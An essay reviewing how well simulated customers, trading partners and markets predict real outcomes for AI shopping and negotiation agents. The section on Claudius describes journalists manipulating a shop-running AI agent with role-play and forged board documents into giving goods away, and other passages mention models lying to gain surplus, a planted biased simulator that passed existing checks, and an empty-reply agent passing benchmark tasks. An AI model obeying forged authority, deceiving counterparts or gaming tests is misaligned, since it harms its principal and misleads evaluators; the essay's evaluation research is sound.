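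τ-bench itself doesn't ask the customer for a rating. It gives an automatic reward, a pass or fail that depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. Participants judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The association between the reward and their judgments was 0.168 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

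The customers weren't necessarily right. They couldn't see the database, so some may have left happy with the wrong booking. In other cases, the agent correctly refused a request that company policy forbade, which usually counted as a pass even though the customer didn't get what she wanted. This version of τ-bench also has known faults in its tasks and rewards. An evaluator interested in both correctness and customer satisfaction has to measure them separately. GPT-5.1's ratings were a poor substitute for the customers' own.

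### Right on average, wrong on particular tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent on GPT-4o and changed only the model playing the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who updated the simulator between two versions of a product could mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in the product.

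The researchers then compared simulated customers with people by calculating a calibration error. They group tasks by difficulty, find the gap between the two success rates in each group, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and average the gaps. Groups with more human conversations count for more. Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size:

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
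|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

calibration error = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points

The average success rate is 50% with both kinds of customer, so anyone who compared only the averages would think the simulation was perfect.

The study used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers chose the tasks so that the simulated success rate would average 50%.

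| US participants | Agent's success with them | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.2% | 15.1 points |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average was almost exactly right, although the rates at individual levels were off by 11.7 points on average. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulation overstated the agent's success by more than 10 points. The difference between the two groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A test that reports a single success rate for one kind of simulated customer would not show this difference.

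Simulation also understated success on the hardest tasks. The agent never completed these with a simulated customer but completed them 30.8% of the time with US participants. But on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0% of participants.

Part of the understatement may be due to chance, because the researchers set each task's difficulty from just five simulated runs. An agent that would complete a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the task would then be counted as having a 0% success rate. Rerunning the simulated conversations after choosing the tasks would have shown how much of the gap was due to chance.

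The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, who more often made the mistake themselves. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would learn little about how to help a confused customer. A successful run can also hide a simulated customer's mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which checks simulated users on τ-bench tasks, found that they broke their instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs.

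### Shoppers and their digital twins

A simulator could match customers in general but imitate individuals poorly. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tested this with Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Forty people each did two shopping tasks, such as finding a $400 monitor or an outfit for a summer wedding. The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet each person's survey answers about their background, shopping habits and personality, and had it repeat the tasks as that person's "digital twin".

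The paper doesn't report standardised effect sizes, so the last column shows values calculated from its means and standard deviations. Each is the difference between the means divided by the typical spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | People | Twins | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per session | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
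| Satisfaction with the chosen product, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.97 | 0.7 |

The twins' conversations were about as long as those of the real people, but a twin chose the same product as its person in only 1.3% of cases, or one in 80. There is no baseline for that figure because nobody in the study repeated the task, and Amazon sells so many monitors that someone who did it twice might pick a different one each time. The twins were clearly no use for predicting a particular purchase, but some may have picked a monitor their person would have liked just as much.

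The twins reported less satisfaction with their products than people did, whereas GPT-5.1 rated more generously than people in the customer-service study. An evaluator therefore can't correct simulated ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. The twins' written comments were also blander. One participant complained that Rufus had shown men's clothing to someone who wanted women's, but the twins rarely mentioned frustration.

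The tasks were hypothetical and ended when the shopper put something in the cart. Everyone found something to buy, so the study couldn't test whether twins would buy nothing when they should.

### Customers who lose interest

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses data from 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. The data includes people who refused to buy, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment. Chen cut off 374 of the conversations at several points, asked Claude to write the customer's next message, and compared it with what the customer had written. Another model call placed each message on a five-step scale from resisting the sale to deciding to buy.

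Claude imitated the eventual buyers well, with an average error of 0.09 steps, but it made the people who never bought seem 0.40 steps more interested than they were. For example, one simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent had written "Busy".

Simulated customers respond more strongly to sales pitches than real ones do, which could change which agent looks best. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 5% and 4%. The simulation would therefore inflate a pushy agent's results far more than those of an agent that asks about the customer's needs.

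Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient almost eliminated the average error. But the simulator then understated eventual buyers' interest, and the gap between the two groups barely changed. The instruction lowered simulated interest without improving predictions of who would lose interest.

All the customers came from one matchmaking service, and no person checked the labels, though a DeepSeek model relabelled some of the messages and found the same pattern. The agent worked for the seller, but a shopping agent's simulated principal could have the same fault. A real buyer whose agent suggested a second bike might say she didn't need one, while a simulated buyer might ask about the price.

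### From customer service to shopping agents

In τ-bench, too, the agent works for the company, so the customer isn't its principal. Most requests have one correct outcome, whereas a shopping agent has to choose among products and prices. The participants, like the models, also followed written instructions. The results therefore show how differently people and models pursue the same assigned goal, but not whether anyone wants what the instructions describe, which is the problem with scripted preferences.

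Simulated customers' tendency to volunteer information probably carries over to tests of shopping agents, since it appeared in both airline and retail tasks, and it could matter even more there. In Project Swap, the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, and a simulated reader who volunteered information would have removed much of that difficulty. Politeness and patience probably matter less, because agents in tests such as AgenticPay get their instructions at the start and then trade without consulting anyone.

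The size of the errors is unlikely to carry over. A 14-point gap in how often an agent completes a booking is little help in predicting how many dollars it would lose when haggling, and that loss also depends on how realistic the artificial trading partner is.

### Attempts to build better simulators

The easiest remedy, changing the prompt, had mixed results when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried it. They told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages containing polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

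Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results from adjusting the simulated customer. Asking it to be less polite lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical name and a city lowered the error by 7.9 points for participants in India but raised it by 8.6 points for those in Kenya.

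Training hasn't reliably helped either. UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, although its developers trained it on 384,000 human conversations with the roles reversed (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*). Its small size may have held it back. HumanLike-7B allows a fairer comparison because it is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to sound more human. It scored 59.8, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5.

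*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results. It collected people's conversations with both good and deliberately bad clothing recommenders. Simulators built from such data did better than a prompted one, especially at adapting to behaviour they hadn't seen before, but none of them matched real people.

Small improvements in a simulation are hard to confirm when another language model judges them. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored pairs of simulations on how faithfully they imitated a real user. Human labels agreed with its choice 80.5% of the time when the two scores differed by one point, and 97.4% of the time when they differed by at least three. Records of real purchases would give researchers a firmer basis for comparison. *UserArena* (2026) collected 59,378 shopping sessions from 5,768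 people, about ten each, so researchers can check a simulated shopper against what the person did across several visits.

### Do simulators put agents in the right order?

The two τ-bench studies can't answer this, because the participants in each study talked to only one agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents that build things such as websites and games. It ranked them by real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent, and then by the reactions of six simulators that replayed 351 other sessions.

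Nine agents make 36 pairs. The simulator that ranked the agents best, which used a published recipe called SimulatorArena with GPT-5 mini, put about 30 pairs in the right order (Kendall's tau of 0.67). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 got about 26 right (tau of 0.44). Guessing would get 18 right on average.

One replay shows how a simulator can miss a difference between agents. A user had asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

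Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulator based on GPT-5.6 Terra to test whether existing quality checks would detect them. One fault was an instruction to favour a particular agent and excuse its errors. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing sets of checks detected it. The behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none of the ten, so a simulator could score well on it and still be biased toward one agent. The researchers' own checks detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

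Those checks also produce an overall score, which combines agreement on rankings with how closely the simulator imitates real users. The Sonnet 5 simulator came first with 70, one point ahead of SimulatorArena's. A developer who chose it for its higher score would put about four more pairs of agents in the wrong order than one who used SimulatorArena's.

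## Do simulated trading partners and markets predict real trade?

A surplus score depends on both sides of a trade. A poor agent can buy a bike for $65 if the seller gives in easily, even though an excellent agent may pay $90 for it when the seller barely moves. A score against one trading partner is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would do against another.

The table gives the average gains of two buyer's agents in an invented example. Agent A opens very low and concedes slowly, while Agent B opens close to a reasonable price.

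| Invented average gain | Seller who concedes gradually | Seller who often walks away from low offers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $35 | $5 |
| Agent B | $25 | $15 |

Agent A would score higher in a test with only the first seller, and Agent B would score higher in a test with only the second. If the agents will meet both kinds, Agent A earns more only when fewer than half of the sellers are the kind that walks away. An evaluator therefore needs to know which sellers the agent is likely to face.

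### What self-play can't measure

Many tests, including AgenticPay, use self-play, in which one model plays both sides. Self-play is easy to run because it needs no other counterpart, but it can't show how well the model would bargain with anyone else. Suppose a model plays both sides of the bike sale, price is the only term, and the two sides always reach a deal. Their gains add up to $40, so the model averages $20 per role however well it bargains. Self-play can still show whether a model wastes value or does better as a buyer than as a seller.

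Zhu and colleagues used self-play to measure joint surplus and paired different models to measure bargaining strength. In self-play, Claude Opus 4.5 created significantly less joint surplus than pairs of business students did, yet it ranked among the frontier models when it negotiated against other models over several terms. The exercises and measures differed, so this isn't a strict reversal, but a firm that saw only the self-play results might have underrated Opus as a negotiator.

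Practising against a copy of itself can make an agent worse against others. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a test built on the video game Minecraft, a team of AI agents repeatedly played an identical team. In a game where the opponent's strategy mattered little, the team's average result against other opponents improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind. In a second game, where the opponent's strategy mattered more, the average fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) found that agents' rankings in a card game could also depend on the opponent. One training recipe produced the best results against all four outside opponents but finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. None of these games involves trade, but haggling resembles the second Minecraft game because the best offer depends on what the other side will do.

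### Competing for the same deal

Tests with one buyer and one seller also leave out rivals. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated a freight market in which shippers pay carriers to move goods. Nine negotiating programs, none of them language models, represented both sides. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then paired them based on shippers' preference for cheaper carriers and carriers' preference for shippers who paid more. A carrier could negotiate a high price with a shipper and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

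The RL program had learned to bargain in isolated negotiations, while the OPT program calculated which offer had the best expected result. The table shows each program's average earnings above the route's reference price when it acted as the carrier, with lost jobs counted as zero.

| Carrier's program | When carriers were scarce | When shippers were scarce |
|---|---|---|
| RL | $142 (1st of 9) | $41 (5th) |
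| OPT | $79 (5th) | $75 (1st) |

RL won a job 84% of the time when carriers were scarce but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce. The few jobs it won when shippers were scarce earned it about $255 each, so an evaluator who averaged only completed deals would have thought it was doing very well in that market.

The researchers also tested nine open language models, from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. They are old and mostly small, so the result is weak evidence about current commercial models. One of the larger ones, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, won only 2.5% of possible jobs because its replies kept hitting a 90-second limit on the researchers' computer, so its score reflects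 the hardware more than the model's bargaining.

### GPT-5 against business students

Negotiations with people provide a more direct test. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the joint surplus on average. Just before a job negotiation with several terms, the students received extra coaching on such negotiations. GPT-5 won 46.2% of the surplus in that negotiation, which is not significantly different from half.

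GPT-5 was always the buyer in the property sale, so some of its advantage might have come from the role. The researchers would have needed to let it sell as well to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role.

GPT-5 also ranked first of 13 models when they haggled over price with one another without extra planning tools. The simulated result was therefore consistent with the human one, since the model that did best against other AI agents also beat trained people. But GPT-5 was the only model that faced the students, so we don't know whether the second-ranked model would also have come second against people, or whether a lower-ranked model would have done better than both.

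### Levels, rankings and directions

A simulation can get prices wrong and still be useful. Suppose that in a simulated test, Agent A pays $75 for a bike and Agent B pays $80, and either agent pays less if it can also approach a second seller. With real sellers, the agents might pay $85 and $92. The test underestimated the prices but ranked the agents correctly. If a second seller also lowers the price in real markets, the test predicted the direction of that effect too. The ranking is all a shopper needs to choose between the agents, but a firm forecasting its savings needs accurate prices.

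Researchers can check some of these predictions by giving AI agents the same market that economists previously gave to people.

#### Finding the market price

Struski and colleagues ran double auctions with language models, copying one that Vernon Smith ran with human traders in 1962. The 11 buyers' values and the 11 sellers' costs both ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply and demand balance at a price of $2.00, with six trades per round. No trader knows this, but Smith's traders got close to it within five rounds.

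Price dispersion in the table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Each cell shows the values for the first and fifth rounds.

| Traders | Average price | Number of trades | Price dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 5 → 6 | 11.8% → 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 → $2.13 | 5.5 → 6.2 | 27.6% → 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 20.1% → 15.6% |
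| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $1.94 → $2.24 | 5.4 → 4.1 | 24.7% → 28.1% |

No model matched the human levels. Even GPT-5.4 mini ended with prices more than three times as dispersed as those of Smith's traders, though its prices did change in the right direction, moving toward $2.00 and becoming less scattered. In the two larger models' markets, dispersion rose and fell from round to round without a clear trend.

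The average price alone can be misleading. GPT-5.4's first-round average was exactly $2.00, but its markets completed fewer than half of the expected trades. The comparison with people is also limited, because the human figures come from one session and the AI figures are averages over ten. Struski and colleagues give no efficiency figure for Smith's traders, so their comparison doesn't show how much more of the available surplus the human market captured.

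An agent's result could also depend on who spoke first. When one side opened the bidding in a GPT-5.4 market, the first agent to reply from the other side nearly always named its own reservation price. An agent whose buyer would pay at most $3.00 would start by offering $3.00, though it could have started at $1.50 and raised the offer later.

#### Sellers who know more than buyers

A car owner often can't tell whether she needs an expensive repair or a cheap one, or which one the mechanic did. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1 and compared it with Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2011 experiment on people.

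Four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and solving it was worth $10 to her. The big repair cost the seller $6 and fixed both kinds of problem, while the small repair cost $2 and fixed only small ones. A dishonest seller could do the small repair for a buyer with a big problem, or charge for the big repair after doing the small one.

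In some markets, a rule required the bill to match the repair. In theory, this makes sellers honest. If they charge $3 for the small repair and $7 for the big one, they earn $1 either way and have no reason to do the wrong repair. Buyers would then choose sellers who earn the same profit on both repairs, because any other seller has an incentive to cheat.

The table compares people with GPT-5.1 agents that were not told what to aim for. Buyers could not recognise a seller from one round to the next. Profits are per person per round.

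| Outcome | People | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit without the rule | $2.36 | $2.04 |
| Seller's profit with the rule | $1.96 | $0.69 |
| Buyer's profit without the rule | $1.21 | $1.61 |
| Buyer's profit with the rule | $2.18 | $1.33 |
| Efficiency without the rule | 13% | 47% |
| Efficiency with the rule | 34% | 9% |

Profits in the human and AI markets were fairly similar without the rule. With the rule, the human market became more efficient and the AI market became much less efficient. A regulator who had tested the rule only on GPT-5.1 would have rejected it, even though it worked with people.

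GPT-5.1's buyers mostly focused on low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. With the rule in force, the average price they paid fell from $4.66 to $2.70, and sellers gave the small repair to nearly every buyer with a big problem. The human sellers did so about half the time.

The efficiency levels are less comparable than they look. Efficiency here counts only income above what the traders would have earned by not trading. Human sellers could earn $1.60 a round by staying out of the market, but AI sellers would earn nothing. The total income of all eight traders, calculated from the published profits, was nearly the same without the rule. The most that trade could produce was $24:

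- people: ($14.28 − $12.80) ÷ ($24 − $12.80) = 13%
- GPT-5.1: ($14.60 − $6.40) ÷ ($24 − $6.40) = 47%

Most of the gap between 13% and 47% therefore comes from the different starting points. The reversal still appears in dollars. With the rule, total income rose to $16.56 among people and fell to $8.04 among the agents.

The agents' instructions mattered even more than whether the traders were people. When Erlei and Meub told the GPT-5.1 sellers to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller, efficiency with the rule was 95%. Someone could probably have found a prompt that matched the human result, but a match obtained that way would be weak evidence that the simulation could predict the effect of a different rule.

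Simulations do sometimes predict the direction of a real effect. In the auctions that Shah and colleagues studied, people and models tended to err in opposite ways, but the differences between auction formats followed the same order for both. A simulation may therefore predict one effect well and another badly, and success with auctions doesn't show that it is reliable for repairs.

### How people bargain outside the laboratory

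Laboratory markets are also artificial, so records of real bargaining are a useful comparison. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) covers over 88 million eBay listings that invited offers. Buyers and sellers exchanged offers on more than 25 million of them.

About a third of these exchanges ended in immediate agreement, and most of the rest ended in a later deal or no deal. People tended to answer a concession with a concession, and they liked offers halfway between the last two. For example, if a buyer offered $60 for a bike and the seller replied with $90, someone would often propose $75. Standard bargaining theory doesn't explain this preference. Liang and Xu's agents also divided gains more evenly than theory predicts, so on this point they at least lean the same way as real bargainers.

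They differ much more in how often they fail to agree. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) analysed about 265,000 negotiations over used cars at American wholesale auctions, where the buyers are professional dealers. About 35% failed. In more than half of the failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so both could have gained from a deal. Altogether the traders lost between 12% and 23% of the available gains.

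Those figures imply that the dealers completed roughly three-quarters of the deals that would have benefited both sides. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of self-play negotiations. The two settings differ in many ways, but an agent that has practised only with counterparts that almost always agree may be unprepared for a dealer who breaks off negotiations.

The person who carries messages between the parties can also affect the result. Wholesale car negotiations go through a mediator, an employee of a third company who phones the two sides. Larsen, Lu and Zhang found in *Intermediaries in Bargaining* that the better mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worse ones. The better mediators did this by helping the parties agree faster, not by pressing them to continue when they disagreed. AI agents that write directly to each other have no mediator.

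#### Working out what a deal was worth

Larsen had to infer the car dealers' reservation prices from their behavior, because nobody had assigned them. Each car first goes through an auction with rising bids. A dealer should stop bidding when the price passes what the car is worth to her, so the final price is close to the second-highest bidder's value. Larsen adjusted many such prices for differences between cars and used them to estimate the distribution of buyers' values.

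If the winning bid is below the seller's secret minimum, it becomes the opening offer in a negotiation. A seller who accepts the offer presumably values the car at that amount or less, and one who ends the negotiation values it at that amount or more. A seller who makes a counter-offer could value the car at more or less than the offer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sellers receive an offer of $10,000. If 30% accept, 10% quit and 60% make a counter-offer, then between 30% and 90% of them value their car at $10,000 or less. Repeating this at other prices gives similar limits for the rest of the distribution of sellers' values, so Larsen reports a range for the lost gains rather than a single figure.

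Other choices can narrow the range, such as the seller's secret minimum, which Larsen and Zhang (2021) used. A higher minimum may bring a better price but makes a sale less likely, so they could infer from a seller's choice how much she minds keeping the car. They then compared what each side earned with what it could have earned by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. By this measure, buyers and sellers had similar bargaining power on average, though manufacturers had much more than other sellers.

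Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, applied similar reasoning to eBay. Their weakest assumption is that people accept or refuse offers rationally, so a buyer who agrees to pay $80 values the item at $80 or more. Further assumptions, such as that buyers with higher values never make lower offers, can make the estimates more precise but also add ways for them to be wrong.

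An evaluator could use these methods to estimate how much of the available gain an agent's customers typically lose. The methods estimate the values of a group, so they can't be used to judge whether $75 was a good price for one buyer's bike. They also depend on people's choices reflecting what things are worth to them, and research on preference reversals gives some reason to doubt that they do.

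### When the customers cheat

Scripted customers rarely forge documents. In November 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Joanna Stern, who loaded the shelves, describes the experiment in an article republished by To Vima.

Claudius first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. With only a few people in the chat, it kept to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then announced a free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. The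 shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

Anthropic then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first. This worked until a reporter produced a forged company document and minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended all profit-making. The two agents discussed the papers and made everything free again. The giveaways would have scored very well on consumer welfare, which counts only the buyers' gains.

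The journalists were trying to make the shop fail, so these losses don't show how it would do with ordinary customers. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude. But the episode shows how much the result depended on the customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), similar agents ran shops in the company's own offices, and weeks with a loss became rare once the agents had newer models and better tools. Anthropic found that the agents had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but that other customers could still easily exploit them.

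### What else happens after two agents agree

Most simulations end a trade when both sides accept a price, but a real shop still has to deliver the goods. In its first months, Claudius tended to promise low prices and fast delivery without checking either. When Anthropic made it check both first, prices and delivery times increased, but its promises became more realistic. Scoring only the agreed terms would have made the original agent look better for customers.

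Refunds and store credits can also undo a gain. The chief executive agent cut discounts at the office shops by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Unlike a discount, a refund gives up all of a sale's revenue, so an evaluator who tracked only discounts would have missed much of what the shops were giving away.

Repeat dealing can change whether a market works, so a one-round test can wrongly predict that no one will trade. When Erlei and Meub ran their repair market for a single round without any rule, buyers represented by the default GPT-5.1 never bought anything. Over 16 rounds, sellers lowered their prices and buyers bought about 77% of the time.

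Reputation had less predictable effects. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before raised the market's total income from about $15 to $20 a round with the default agents, but lowered it from about $15 to $10 when sellers were told to look after only themselves. One-off tests can also reward behaviour that would backfire later. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations between models, those that lied more than their counterpart tended to get a slightly larger share of the joint surplus, but no model had to face the same counterpart again after being caught.

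Real sellers can also adapt once they know that agents are shopping, for example by rewriting product descriptions, which sometimes raised sales in Allouah and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic's staff also adapted as customers when they grew tired of asking Claudius for discounts and moved on to other schemes, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. A scripted counterpart that uses the same tactics every time can't reproduce this adaptation, and an agent's score against it may go out of date as soon as sellers learn the agent's habits.

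A deployed agent may also have to handle many requests at once. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that its shopkeeping agent was very good at a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it fits with Anthropic and Andon Labs' suspicion that Claudius failed in the newsroom because it lost track of its goals as conversations and instructions piled up. A simulation that runs one short negotiation at a time would not create that problem.

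### Measuring what a deployed agent earned

For a shop, price minus cost is the principal's surplus, so Project Vend's profits are close to the measure an evaluator would want. But Anthropic doesn't report the largest profit the shops could have made, or what a competent human manager would have earned with the same fridges and customers. We can see that the agent stopped losing money in most weeks, but not how much more it could have earned.

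Readers also can't tell from the profits which change helped, because Anthropic upgraded the model, rewrote the instructions, added tools and opened new locations during the same period. Anthropic suspects the shops may have started making money in spite of the chief executive agent. To test this, it would have had to run some shops with that agent and similar shops without it.

Results for a deployed buyer's agent would be harder to interpret. A company can compare the price the agent paid with the list price, but the difference is the discount, not the buyer's surplus. If an agent gets $20 off a $95 bike that is worth $70 to its principal, the company records a $20 saving even though the principal has lost $5.

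## What would a valid test of faithful representation require?

The company that records a $20 saving on the $95 bike has measured the discount correctly, but it is wrong if it then claims that its agent served the buyer well. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that validity belongs to what people take a score to mean, not to the test itself. The $20 saving may be good evidence that the agent can haggle but poor evidence that the buyer gained.

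Messick describes two threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, a test leaves out part of what it claims to measure, such as whether the buyer wanted a bike at all. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to what the test claims to measure changes the score. For example, Liu's negotiation test requires replies in a strict machine-readable format. One model, gpt-oss-20b, needed an average of 1.3 retries per negotiation to meet it, while no other model averaged more than 0.19. Liu says this may have lowered its scores, but a buyer whose app repaired such errors automatically would care only about how the model bargained.

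### From a score to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument that leads from a score to a decision. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, apply this framework to simulations that test health professionals. The argument has four steps, any of which can fail. Here they are for a test of bike-buying agents:

| Step | Claim | How it could be false |
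|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The $25 in the record is what the buyer gained | She already owned a bike |
| Generalization | An average over 50 tasks shows how the agent does on tasks of this kind | All 50 sellers were unusually patient |
| Extrapolation | The agent would do as well in a real market | Human sellers walk away more often |
| Decision | The buyer should use the agent | A simple rule would do just as well for free |

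Cook and Hatala recommend listing the assumptions behind each step and testing the most doubtful ones first. For a simulation with invented principals and artificial sellers, extrapolation is probably the most doubtful step. Another 10,000 simulated negotiations would make the average more precise but would not support the extrapolation.

A test can also be good for one decision and bad for another. Cook and Hatala's example is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Experts no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treatment often doesn't help, but it is still useful for monitoring men after treatment. Similarly, a simulation that helps a developer find bugs may be too weak for a shopper to use in deciding which agent to trust with $500.

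*The interpretation-use argument* notes that Kane offered the four steps as "examples and not as a checklist", so evaluators can add others. Faithful representation seems to need one more step, in which the evaluator shows that the agent would still act for its principal when someone else stood to profit from a worse deal.

### What reviews of AI benchmarks found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

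| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

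*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of AI agents for task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that a passing score reflects real success. Seven tests had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

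An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, and did better than an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed were designed to be impossible, so the correct result was an unchanged database.

A marketplace test could have the same flaw, since an agent that never buys anything never exceeds a budget. Evaluators can check for this by running an agent that does nothing and another that accepts every first offer. If either scores well, the test needs fixing.

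### A test with real principals

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare several agents that buy used goods. It could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit people who want to buy something, and give each one $150 to spend or keep.
2. Let them inspect some goods, and measure what each item is worth to them.
3. Have them instruct an agent in their own words, without showing the agent the measured values.
4. Send the agents to a mix of sellers, including people.
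5. Draw one decision per person at random and carry it out with real goods and money, so that every decision matters.

If the test hides the measured values from the agent, as Project Swap did with its participants' rankings, the agent has to learn what it needs by asking. For example, a buyer may forget to mention that she needs a small frame, and a good agent might think to check.

#### Measuring what the bike is worth

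If an experimenter asks a buyer for her maximum price, she may name a low figure in the hope of a better deal. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism removes that incentive. The buyer names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She buys at the drawn price if it is at or below her figure, and otherwise doesn't buy.

Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays. The table shows her gain if the bike is worth $100 to her.

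| Price drawn | She says $80 | She says $100 | She says $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $90 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

Saying $100 is never worse than saying anything else, but the penalty for a wrong answer can be small. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $150, saying $80 makes her miss a worthwhile purchase 13% of the time, and each miss costs her $10 on average. That comes to about $1.33 per decision, which may not be enough to make her think hard about whether to say $80 or $100.

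People also misunderstand the mechanism. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (Cason and Plott, 2014) used it to measure a preference that was already known and got the wrong result. The paper concluded that some subjects had misunderstood the rules, apparently thinking they would trade at the price they named. A buyer who believes that has a reason to name a price below $100. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the errors, but found that this misunderstanding couldn't also explain people's choices in closely related versions of the task.

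Experimenters can detect such errors without knowing their cause. They could first offer each participant a token and promise to buy it back for $10. Anyone who says they would pay at most $7 for the token has made a mistake and probably needs more practice before valuing a bike.

Even a buyer who understands the rules will consider her alternatives. If she knows she can get an identical bike elsewhere for $50, she shouldn't name more than about $50, however much she wants a bike. The price she names then measures what this bike adds to her existing options, and the laboratory should say so when it reports her gain. It should also have her choose directly between some of the goods, because people sometimes choose the good they priced lower.

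#### What to compare the agent with

An average gain of $22 means little by itself, so the laboratory needs comparisons. These figures are invented:

| Who buys | Average gain per task |
|---|---|
| The agent | $22 |
| A simple rule that offers 80% of the asking price for the cheapest suitable item | $20 |
| A person buying for herself | $18 |
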